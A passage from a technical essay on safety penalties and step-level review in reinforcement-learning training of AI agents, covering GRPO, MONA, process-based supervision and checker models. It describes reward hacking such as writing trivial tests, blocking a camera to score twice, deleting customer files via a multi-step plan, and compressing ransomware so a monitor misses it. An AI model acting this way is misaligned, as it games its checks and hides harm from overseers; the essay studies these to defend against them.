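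GRPO can cancel the adjustable penalty weight η, just as it cancelled λ in the weighted sum. If all eight attempts at the server task succeed and one of them deleted files without asking, raising η doesn't change that attempt's advantage. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies this cancellation as one of two reasons why a safety budget fails when developers add it to GRPO without other changes. SafeDojo computes separate advantages for task reward and safety violations before combining them, so η still has an effect. But if each set of advantages is divided by its own standard deviation, the advantages no longer reflect how severe a violation was. When only one attempt in a group of eight has a violation, it gets the same safety advantage whether the violation was trivial or disastrous.

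A constraint also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in practice. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) compared the two forms on a 7-billion-parameter clinical agent. The agent missed 83.6% of needed referrals after GRPO training on a single combined reward, and still missed 82.1% after constrained GRPO. Missing referrals are hard to score by selecting steps, because the harm comes from a step the agent didn't take and the reviewer has to catch it at a later one. In one case, the untrained model found an irregular rectal mass, diagnosed cancer and treated the patient locally instead of referring them.

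### Choosing the steps

The simplest selection rule is a fixed list of actions, such as payments, deletions and outgoing emails. A program can apply the list to every step with very little computation, and nothing the policy writes in its reasoning can change the result. But tool names are a poor indicator of danger. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database may use the same tool with different inputs, and an agent can also delete files through a general-purpose command line that isn't on the list.

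In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to check an agent's actions. The model's F1 score on one benchmark rose from 69.2 to 75.2 when the training data included ordinary tasks that used the same tools as the harmful ones.

A classifier can take the context into account. *ToolSafe* (2026) introduced TS-Guard, which predicts whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to an attack, and how safe the action is. Its training reward falls with each wrong prediction. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, TS-Guard passed 94.4% of safe actions and caught 74.7% of unsafe ones. Another checker, AgentDoG, caught 98.8% of the unsafe actions but passed 26.5% of the safe ones. If these checkers selected which steps to score, TS-Guard would leave about a quarter of the unsafe actions unscored, and AgentDoG would send most of the safe ones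 to the reviewer.

A reviewer can instead read the whole attempt and flag the steps that need a score. This gives the reviewer the most context but saves little work, because the reviewer still has to read everything. The acting model could also select the steps to score. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains an agent to choose when to run a safety check, using automated scores for complete trajectories. This uses fewer resources than a separate reviewer, but it lets the model under review control when a review happens.

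### What selection misses and what it saves

Suppose a selector finds 90% of risky steps and a reviewer catches 90% of those. Out of 1,000 risky steps, 900 reach the reviewer, who catches 810. The other 190, or 19%, go uncaught because the selector misses 100 and the reviewer approves 90.

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 10% of risky steps that the selector fails to pick. A reviewer that catches 90% of the risky steps it reads would miss 10% if it read every step, so selection nearly doubles the misses, to 19%.

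Scoring only the selected steps reduces false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 risky steps are mixed with 99,000 harmless ones, the selector wrongly flags 5% of the harmless steps, and the reviewer wrongly penalises 10% of the harmless steps it reads.

| Method | Steps read | Risky steps missed | Harmless steps penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Review selected steps | 5,850 | 190 | 495 |

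Scoring only the selected steps misses 90 more risky steps but avoids wrongly penalizing more than 9,000 harmless ones. If reviewers tend to reject unfamiliar steps, selection helps those steps most, as long as the selector doesn't flag them more often than other steps.

These errors also distort the constrained form. Even after training had removed every risky step, the reviewer in this example would still flag 0.5% of the remaining steps. If the limit were below 0.5%, η would keep rising and training would keep punishing harmless behaviour. Missed risky steps make the policy look safer than it is. This bias is the second failure in *Safety as a Budget*, which corrects it by labelling a few hundred training responses and fitting a curve that converts the scorer's output into a calibrated cost.

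### Auditing actions but not the thinking behind them

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a scheme that selects steps by whether they affect the outside world. He credited the idea mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes reconstructed the scheme in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* after a long exchange with Karnofsky:

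1. The AI thinks in a sealed environment. It can read a stored copy of the internet, but it cannot send anything out or talk to people.
2. When the task calls for a real-world action, such as sending an email or running a command on a server, the AI proposes it.
3. For a small share of proposals, people pause the AI and judge how reasonable the action looks, without carrying it out.
4. That judgment is the only training signal, and it changes only the thinking done since the previous action.
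5. The other proposals can go ahead without an audit.

Nobody reviews the AI's thinking. It could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow, and people could audit only the email it then proposed.

The scheme addresses the danger that an AI takes a slightly manipulative or power-seeking action that nobody notices, does better at its task as a result, and is rewarded for it. Over many rounds, training could make such actions bolder and better hidden. Under the scheme, rewards don't depend on what an action led to, so training cannot reinforce an action for having worked. Byrnes accepts that this solves the problem. He expects the AI to learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but he tentatively agrees with Karnofsky that this habit would not lead to a catastrophe.

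Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree about whether the AI might still acquire harmful long-term goals. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely under the scheme than training an AI to pursue unintended outcomes. Byrnes considers it a serious unsolved problem. He argues that predicting an auditor's verdict requires predicting an action's consequences, so training may produce an AI with preferences about those consequences. A comment on Karnofsky's later post *3 levels of threat obfuscation* makes the same argument.

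Karnofsky's scheme selects steps much as a safety-only mixture would, but it has no outcome reward. Adding one would partly restore the danger the scheme removes, because the outcome reward would reinforce harmful actions that worked if the selector or the reviewer missed them.

Without an outcome reward, the audits also have to judge whether an action advances the project. Byrnes argues that an auditor who lacks the project's context can't do this, as in the aeroplane bolts example. He compares the auditor to a manager checking one step of someone else's project, who might have to redo much of the project to judge that step well.

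In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing a laser sensor proposes to buy an official laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The purchase is useful only if the AI is unsure, and the auditor can't tell whether it is. The AI may already know the answer and have learned that such proposals score well.

Byrnes's essay quotes Karnofsky on other points but gives no reply from him to this objection. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the MONA method, comes closest to an answer in a comment on *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*. He thinks he could probably suggest ways for any AI lab to reach its goals better, "given enough internal context". This supports the idea that an overseer can improve on a capable system's choices, but Shah's claim depends on context that Byrnes's auditor lacks.

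The objection is weaker when audits cover only safety. An auditor can see that paying $225 to a standards body is harmless without knowing whether it helps, and the outcome reward can measure whether it does. But some harms depend on context. Whether a deletion is safe depends on who needs the file, and whether sharing personal data is a leak depends on who authorised it.

### How near existing systems come

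Three systems from 2026 implement parts of the proposal.

| System | Model it trains | What receives the training score | Does task success count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBAS | The acting model | A whole trajectory | Yes |
| StepGuard | A separate checker | The checker's verdict on an action or trajectory | No |
| StepSafe | A separate checker | The checker's decision at each step | No |

The full proposal would train the acting model with an outcome reward and separate penalties for risky steps. RUBAS trains the acting model but combines everything into one score. StepGuard and StepSafe evaluate individual steps but do not train the acting model.

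*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on their helpfulness and on the safety of their tool choices, tool inputs and replies. GPT-5.1 wrote a checklist for each task. Programs checked nearly all the items, and a judge model decided whether the agent had refused. The reward for the whole trajectory was a weighted average of the four scores, each from −1 to 1, with a deduction if the reasoning trace was empty. Incomplete attempts got −0.5.

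This works more like a penalty that other terms can offset than a limit on harm. With equal weights, a trajectory that gives a tool dangerous inputs but is otherwise perfect scores (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as a completely safe but useless one. The score covers the whole trajectory, so a harmful tool call also counts against the safe steps around it.

The team trained three models on 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 involved harmful requests. In the table, risk is the average of four safety measures, and lower is better. The simpler reward depended on whether the agent refused harmful requests and, for sensitive requests, used only tools from a safe list.

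| Model | Risk before training | Risk with simpler reward | Risk with RUBAS | Tool-use accuracy before | Tool-use accuracy with RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 15.9 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | Training failed | 28.2 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

RUBAS clearly beat the simpler reward on the smallest model but only narrowly on Qwen3-14B. On Qwen3-8B, removing the score for safe replies raised risk by 12.0 points, while removing the score for tool choices raised it by 5.7. Removing the score for tool inputs lowered risk by 6.2 points but also reduced tool-use accuracy. The check on the final reply therefore mattered most, though checks on intermediate actions also helped.

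StepGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model that checks each tool call before it runs. Zheng and colleagues built its training data around single risky decisions. They generated an unsafe trajectory, kept everything before its first unsafe action, and wrote two safe continuations, one in which the agent refused and one in which it found a safe way to finish the task. The history was the same in each case, so the checker had to judge the action itself. During GRPO training, it earned half the reward for a correct verdict and the other half for also naming the type of risk. The algorithm gave extra weight to whichever class of examples, safe or unsafe, the checker was getting wrong more often.

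On two benchmarks in which attackers try to hijack an agent, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, to about 5%. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. Results were less favourable on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests. The score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

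Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a checker to decide when to intervene. It can let the agent continue, ask a question or stop the action. Annotators (in this case a language model) marked when each risk first became visible, when the violation occurred and when it was last possible to prevent harm. The reward for each decision depends on its timing:

| Situation | Continue | Ask | Stop |
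|---|---|---|---|
| No risk visible yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, violation still ahead | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The proposed action is the violation, but harm can be prevented later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Violation has occurred, harm can still be prevented later | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

On five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version of StepSafe failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe trajectories and raised no alarm in 80.0% of safe ones. StepGuard's figures were 32.7% and 78.5%. The 8-billion-parameter version of StepSafe missed fewer unsafe trajectories (21.7%) but also let fewer safe ones through without an alarm (74.8%). All three models missed more than the 19% in the worked example, even though they had no second reviewer to add misses.

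Gu and colleagues also tested how to turn step scores into advantages. With one reward per trajectory, their checker missed 31.5% of unsafe trajectories. Normalising step rewards over the whole task raised the miss rate to 34.8%, because the many routine steps dominated training. Comparing only decisions made at the same point in the same task lowered it to 26.4%, but produced more false alarms. Adding safety penalties to the training of a model that takes actions would lead to the same problem, since most of its steps would also be routine.

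### When the method is unfamiliar

A step's effect can be clear even when its method isn't. Professionals mistook move 37 for a blunder, but anyone could see that it affected nothing outside the game. Karnofsky's scheme relies on this difference by requiring approval for any action that leaves the sealed environment, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The selector therefore only has to identify what a step can change, even when the method is unfamiliar.

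Judging the selected action is harder. A permission system can detect that a command will run on a live server, but the reviewer must work out what the command will do. Suppose the selector still finds 90% of risky steps when they use unfamiliar methods, but the reviewer catches only 60% of the ones it receives. Together they would miss 46% of those risky steps. They would also miss a harmful plan if every step in it looked harmless on its own.

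Trained classifiers depend more on resemblance to past examples. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on two sources of risk, malicious user instructions and instructions hidden in outside content, and tested it on six others. It classified 74.9% of trajectories correctly, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources and 49.6% for the untrained model. This is good evidence that the classifier learned more than a list of known threats. However, the test held out sources of risk rather than ways of carrying out an action. It also used completed trajectories, which can include the results of an action. In addition, the benchmark's categories had guided the design of the training data.

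Other results suggest that recognition often fails to transfer. In Gu and colleagues' tests, two general content filters missed 47.0% and 75.6% of unsafe trajectories, many of which contained nothing that looked harmful in isolation. Loye and colleagues warn that RUBAS may fail on attacks outside the categories used in training, and they recommend human confirmation for high-impact actions.

A selector could flag every step whose effect it cannot predict. This would catch more unfamiliar dangers but also send more harmless new methods to a reviewer who may reject them. Instead of rejecting a step, the reviewer can ask for clarification, such as which files a command will delete and whether a backup exists. A new method can pass that check even if the reviewer doesn't understand why it works. In the RUBAS study, the RUBAS-trained agent similarly asked for confirmation when a user told it to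 "clear unnecessary files", while most of the comparison models deleted files.

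## Harmful plans spread over several steps

A reviewer can approve every step of a plan without noticing that the plan as a whole is harmful. Suppose an agent that has to free up space on a company's server moves a folder of customer files into temporary storage. Forty steps later, it empties temporary storage, which deletes the files. A reviewer who judges each action on its own approves both, because moving files is easy to undo and emptying temporary storage is routine.

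A reviewer who reads the whole history could connect the two actions, but that takes much more work. An attempt with 50 actions contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the actions in any of them might be harmful together.

The outcome reward then trains the policy to repeat the plan. The attempt succeeds because the server has more free space, so training reinforces the harmful steps along with the rest, just as it reinforced the sign errors in the lucky trajectory. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) states this effect as a theorem. If a few attempts happen to combine the two actions and score better than the rest, training makes both actions more likely, even if the policy didn't plan the deletion.

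Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of reward hacking in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, the policy receives a high reward for an undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps. At least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that total but not individually sufficient. The server plan is an example of multi-step reward hacking.

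In these definitions, a step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment. A written maths solution that earns one reward at the end is therefore a single step, however many lines it has.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted reviewer

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

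rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

so rewards from later steps count toward earlier ones. MONA instead maximises

immediate reward + approval

for the current step alone. The approval is the reviewer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and the reviewer makes it without seeing what the action led to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the reviewer at the time.

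In the server example, the reward for freeing space would no longer reach the step that moved the customer files. That step's reward would depend only on the reviewer's opinion of it, and moving files from one folder to another doesn't free any space.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, a policy could earn more reward only by influencing the state that its current action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval. Under ordinary training, it could also gain by influencing any later state or reward. A MONA policy therefore has no incentive to set up a hack for later, but it can still gain by misleading the reviewer about the current action.

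The theorem covers incentives and doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. A step that looks good on its own might happen to set up a hack that a later step could complete. A model might also pursue hacks because of goals it acquired elsewhere in training, a concern the team credits to the researcher Richard Ngo.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In the test-writing experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length, and it had ten times the weight of the test score. The team trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, the prompt described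 it as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

MONA and ordinary training used the same scores. They differed only in whether the program's score also counted toward the writing of the tests. Suppose thorough tests lead to a program that passes 70% of them, and trivial tests lead to one that passes them all. Both sets of tests are valid and correct. Leaving out the smaller terms, the rewards are:

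| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by 0.3, while MONA is indifferent between the two sets.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy was hacking consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA policy sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the policy's own tests but higher on reference tests that neither policy had seen. Farquhar and colleagues give these results as graphs, without exact figures. Both policies tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced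 them.

A separate experiment on loan applications had a similar result. Ordinary training produced a two-step hack, and MONA avoided it. But ordinary training doesn't always find such plans. In another environment, the team expected two bidding agents to learn to let each other win auctions cheaply. The agents tried this and earned more, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The team suspects its training setup was the reason.

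MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the policy could use the second step alone to write a program that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer. Single-step hacks also persist when the reward covers several steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy on conversations with a simulated patient and rewarded it with the average score of up to four replies. The policy exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model as a policy trained on single replies, for example by packing several questions into one message.

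### Blocking the camera

The camera experiment uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The policy earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the policy should be able to score only once. But if the policy first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score with both boxes.

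The team calculated approval using the best policy under the intended rule, which deducts a point for the second box. A move's approval is the score this policy would earn from the new position onward.

Suppose the intended policy needs ten more moves to finish, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 25. A move toward finishing leaves nine moves, so its MONA reward is −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. A move toward blocking the camera leaves eleven moves for the intended policy, so its reward is −0.01 + 0.89 = 0.88. MONA therefore favours the move toward finishing. Ordinary training favours the hack because it compares total rewards, which are 0.90 for one box and 1.75 for two.

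The table shows what neural-network policies did after training, from the team's released data.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice (%) | Behaved as intended (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| MONA | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Heath (2026) reports these figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* but did not repeat the full training runs, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did reproduce a simpler version of the experiment, in which an algorithm calculates the best move for every position.

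Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training removed this behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces, not just which strategies the policy tries.

### How good the approval has to be

The camera runs used perfect approval, which no real reviewer can give. In the example above, the right move scores only 0.02 higher than the wrong one, so a small error in the approval could make the wrong move score higher. When the team added random noise to the approval, the one-step policy failed more often.

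Letting a fixed number of later rewards (the horizon) count toward each step restored performance, because the policy could then learn from actual scores. A longer horizon also made hacking more likely. Even with heavy noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but the researchers could identify it only because they could count the hacks. A developer who cannot detect a hack would have to guess how many steps it takes. The safe horizon was longer in a version where the policy needed more boxes to block the camera.

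The team also trained a policy with no approval. It needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than a policy trained with very noisy approval. This offers some support for leaving a step unscored when a reviewer could only guess at its value, at least where training limits how far back later rewards can influence earlier steps.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the policy never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity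 to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The second classifier also needs examples labelled as hacking, and a reviewer who cannot recognise the hack could not supply them.

Other work on multi-step hacks is still at an early stage. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a different defence and leaves hacks that use a sequence of intermediate actions to future work.

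### When approval depends on results

Noisy approval mostly makes a MONA policy less capable. But approval based on observed outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking, even though later rewards don't count toward earlier steps.

In the camera example, suppose the approval for a move is the highest score any policy could earn from the new position, including by hacking. A move toward the camera leaves 24 of the hack's 25 moves, so its reward is −0.01 + 1.76 = 1.75. A move toward finishing with one box leaves the hack 26 moves away, so its reward is only 1.73.

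| Source of the approval | Reward for a move toward finishing | Reward for a move toward the camera |
|---|---|---|
| The intended policy's future score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| The highest possible future score | 1.73 | 1.75 |

The training is equally short-sighted in both rows, but in the second it teaches the hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the best achievable future reward, MONA finds the policy that is best under the measured reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but it also means that when the measured reward has a loophole, accurate forecasts of that reward lead MONA to exploit it.

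Hacking returned in the loan experiment when the team replaced the reviewer's opinion of the first step with the score a frozen model earned by finishing the task from there. The policy being trained could no longer coordinate its first step with its own later choices, but it quickly learned to steer the frozen model toward decisions that scored well.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

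| How the reviewer forms the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rewards only plans the reviewer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the policy continues | Misses value that the reviewer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a hack to score well and rate it highly |
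| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The policy can nudge the reviewer into completing a hack |
| Lets the policy finish in a simulator | The policy can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the policy finish for real | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They haven't tested the whole range in a realistic setting.

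The rule against observed outcomes also excludes success labels such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on how continuations turn out. Suppose a frozen model finishes the test-writing task eight times from the trivial set of tests and eight times from the thorough set. If its program passes every test in seven of the continuations from the trivial set and four from the thorough set, the success labels are 0.875 and 0.5. A process reward model trained on these labels would teach the policy to write trivial tests, even if training ignored all later rewards.

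### What this means for selective mixtures

Farquhar and colleagues did not test a mixture that scores only some steps, so we can only infer its behaviour from their results. But their ordinary training was already a mixed reward. It scored both steps of the test-writing task and added the scores, and the policy still learned the hack. Scoring fewer steps would reduce supervision without removing the incentive to hack. A rule that selects steps for their relevance to safety would probably skip the test-writing step.

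A larger weight on step scores would help only if the reviewer noticed the problem. In the earlier example, trivial tests gain 0.3 at the next step. If the reviewer scored them zero, a step-score weight above 0.3 could cancel that gain. But the reviewer rates both sets of tests as equally correct, so no weight can cancel it.

Combining a safety penalty with an outcome reward could teach an agent to hide harmful actions. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A monitor scans outgoing code, and training penalises the agent when the monitor detects an attack. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the monitor misses it. Under MONA, the compression step would earn no extra approval, because the reviewer wouldn't see it as improving the plan.

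Both the outcome and step versions of GRPO count later rewards toward earlier steps. To get MONA's protection, a GRPO scheme would have to compare alternative actions from the same point and leave out everything that happens afterwards.

That change would undermine the purpose of a selective mixture, because the outcome reward could no longer reach unscored steps and the policy would have no reward to learn from there. When the outcome reward does reach those steps, the policy can discover good methods that no reviewer understands, but it can also discover multi-step hacks.

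A possible compromise is to pass the outcome reward back only where the policy can't affect the measure of success. In a maths problem with a known answer, the policy's working can't change the verifier. The outcome reward may still reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but it can't teach the policy to tamper with the check. The risk of tampering is much greater when the policy writes its own tests or can move a box in front of the camera.

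### The cost of excluding strategies nobody understands

MONA gives up good strategies that the reviewer can't understand along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They describe a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will have good consequences.

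A policy trained with MONA can do more than imitate people. The team proves that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each new position, the policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert.

Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he suggests that by the time AI systems are powerful enough for alignment to matter most, this kind of training might leave them unable to do anything significant. His forecast assumes systems that learn somewhat like human brains, and he says it might not apply to language models.

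Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough that no single step could do unacceptable damage. For highly capable systems, these steps might have to be very small, which would leave more of the planning to the reviewer.

In early 2025, the team that developed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of the time. The possible harm was still limited, and developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it became catastrophic, so the team advised improving monitoring first. They saw a stronger case for MONA once developers could no longer reliably detect or correct a system's hacks. They thought it might be needed sooner if a developer couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures and didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

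## How a model in training responds to unscored steps

When a reviewer abstains by giving no verdict on a step, the step gets the default value. The objection to abstention is that it lets unfamiliar reasoning escape review. This could happen without the policy planning it, because the policy writes the same kind of step in many ways during training. If some of those ways leave the reviewer unsure, and a flawed step gets a higher reward when it is unscored than when it is scored, training makes those ways more common.

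### The default value

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. A step earns +1 if it passes review, −1 if it fails, and the default value, d, if the reviewer abstains.

In familiar form, the reviewer catches a flawed step 80% of the time, so the step earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. In unfamiliar form, the reviewer abstains 70% of the time and does as well as before the other 30%. The flawed step then earns

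0.7d + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 0.7d − 0.18

A sound step passes 95% of the time in familiar form and earns 0.9. When the reviewer does judge an unfamiliar version, it passes only 60% of the time, which is worth 0.2. The unfamiliar sound step therefore earns

0.7d + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.7d + 0.06

| Default value d | Flawed, familiar | Flawed, unfamiliar | Sound, familiar | Sound, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
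| −1 | −0.60 | −0.88 | 0.90 | −0.64 |
| −0.6 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.90 | −0.36 |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.18 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | −0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At d = 0, the criticism is correct that the flawed step gains 0.42 by being unfamiliar, but the sound step loses 0.84. Removing the flawed step's gain requires a default of −0.6 or less, and removing the sound step's loss requires at least 1.2, so no single default does both. A default of 1.2 would also exceed the reward for a pass, so the policy would gain reward by confusing the reviewer at every step.

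Changing d changes the reward for both unfamiliar steps by the same amount, so the sound step always earns 0.24 more than the flawed one. In familiar form, the sound step earns 1.5 more. Only further information about the step can widen the 0.24 gap.

At d = 0, the familiar sound step still earns the most, so a policy that can write it gains nothing by switching to a disguised flaw unless the flaw brings in extra outcome reward, as deleting files without asking did for the server agent. To beat the familiar sound step, that extra reward must exceed 1.5 if the flaw is in familiar form but only 1.08 if it is in unfamiliar form, so abstention lowers the threshold by about 28% in this example.

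Game theory offers some support for abstention as a deterrent. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, studied a classifier that announces its rule to candidates, who can then spend resources to change how they appear but not their true quality. In their main example, true quality is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and candidates above 0 deserve to be accepted. Suppose candidates are willing to exaggerate by up to one point to get in. Without abstention, the quarter of candidates between −1 and 0 exaggerate enough to be accepted. If the classifier abstains on anyone who appears to be between −1 and 1, candidates below 0 can no longer reach the threshold for acceptance, so they stop exaggerating. However, deserving candidates between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to get in.

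Abstention deters cheating in this model because a candidate gets nothing from it, just as with a rejection. The equivalent for step rewards is to set the default d to −1, the value of a fail. The unfamiliar flawed step then earns −0.88, but the unfamiliar sound step earns −0.64, which is less than a flawed step in familiar form earns.

### Auditing some of the unscored steps

Escalation can separate the two steps because it produces new information. Suppose unscored steps earn 0, but a perfect audit examines a share e of them and penalises each flawed one it finds by L. The unfamiliar flawed step then earns −0.18 − 0.7 × e × L, which falls to −0.6 when e × L reaches 0.6. The designer could achieve this by auditing 60% of unscored steps with a penalty of 1, 20% with a penalty of 3, or 5% with a penalty of 12.

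The same audit can add a bonus for sound steps. To restore the unfamiliar sound step to 0.9, the audited share times the bonus must reach 1.2. Auditing 20% of unscored steps, with a penalty of 3 and a bonus of 6, would remove both the flawed step's gain and the sound step's loss.

Real audits make mistakes. If an audit catches only a share q of the flawed steps it examines, e × L must rise to 0.6/q. If the audit also wrongly penalises a share f of the sound steps, each unfamiliar sound step loses 0.42 × f/q on average. The table leaves out the bonus to show the damage from the penalty alone.

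| Audit | Flawed steps caught (q) | Sound steps penalised (f) | Required e × L | Unfamiliar sound step earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Same as the first reviewer | 80% | 40% | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1.20 | −0.36 |

The coin toss gives the same result as a default of −0.6 because it penalises sound and flawed steps alike. To keep the unfamiliar sound step above zero, an audit must catch flawed steps at least seven times as often as it penalises sound ones. A slower reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge is unlikely to manage that.

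Rare audits with large penalties also work badly under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of a penalty when only one attempt receives it and the others tie. Doubling the penalty therefore can't make up for halving the number of audits, and the designer has to audit more steps or stop dividing by the standard deviation. No published experiment seems to have tested random audits of unscored steps while training a reasoning policy.

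### Why zero is not neutral in GRPO

A default reward of zero can penalize or encourage an unscored step, because GRPO subtracts the group average from every reward. Suppose eight attempts differ only in one step. If seven pass review and the reviewer abstains on the eighth, the average is 0.875, and the unscored attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, a heavy penalty. If the other seven fail, it gets +2.65, which strongly encourages the unscored step. Since failures are more common on hard problems, where review matters most, training would push the policy on those problems towards steps the reviewer cannot judge.

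Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, proved a closely related result for agents that search for answers. In their setting, the policy abstains, by declining to answer, whereas the reviewer abstains in a selective mixture. A wrong answer costs λ and an abstention earns 0. When no attempt in a group of G is right and k of them abstain, the advantages are

- abstention: +√((G − k)/k)
- wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

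The penalty λ appears in neither formula. Two abstentions in a group of eight get +1.73 each, the same as two right answers among six wrong ones, so GRPO reinforces abstaining on a hard question as strongly as solving it. In the experiment, a penalty of only 0.1 drove abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 training steps. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the size of the penalty would affect training.

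*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) made the same change when teaching models to say "I don't know" on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with a credit of 0.85 for saying so. A Qwen model trained against an answer key abstained on 38% of questions and got 16% wrong. When another language model judged the answers, the Qwen model abstained on 17% and got 33% wrong, because the lenient judge kept rewarding wrong answers. A stricter judge raised abstention to 63% and cut wrong answers to 4%, but also cut right answers from 50% to 33%. Each credit setting had only one or two runs. If the pattern carries over to step review, a designer needs to know how generously the reviewer scores the steps it judges before choosing a default value.

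The default could instead vary with the problem. *TIAR* (2026) points out that with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The paper replaces the fixed 0 with the expected loss that abstaining avoids minus the expected gain it gives up. For a success rate p, this is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Abstaining then earns 0.6 on a question the policy gets right 20% of the time, and −0.6 on one it gets right 80% of the time.

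When a reviewer abstains from scoring a step, the neutral choice under GRPO is to give that step the average reward of the other attempts in the group. Its advantage is then zero, so training makes the step neither more nor less likely. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a flaw in an unfamiliar form goes uncorrected when training would have discouraged it in a familiar one.

### Rewarding only the measured tasks

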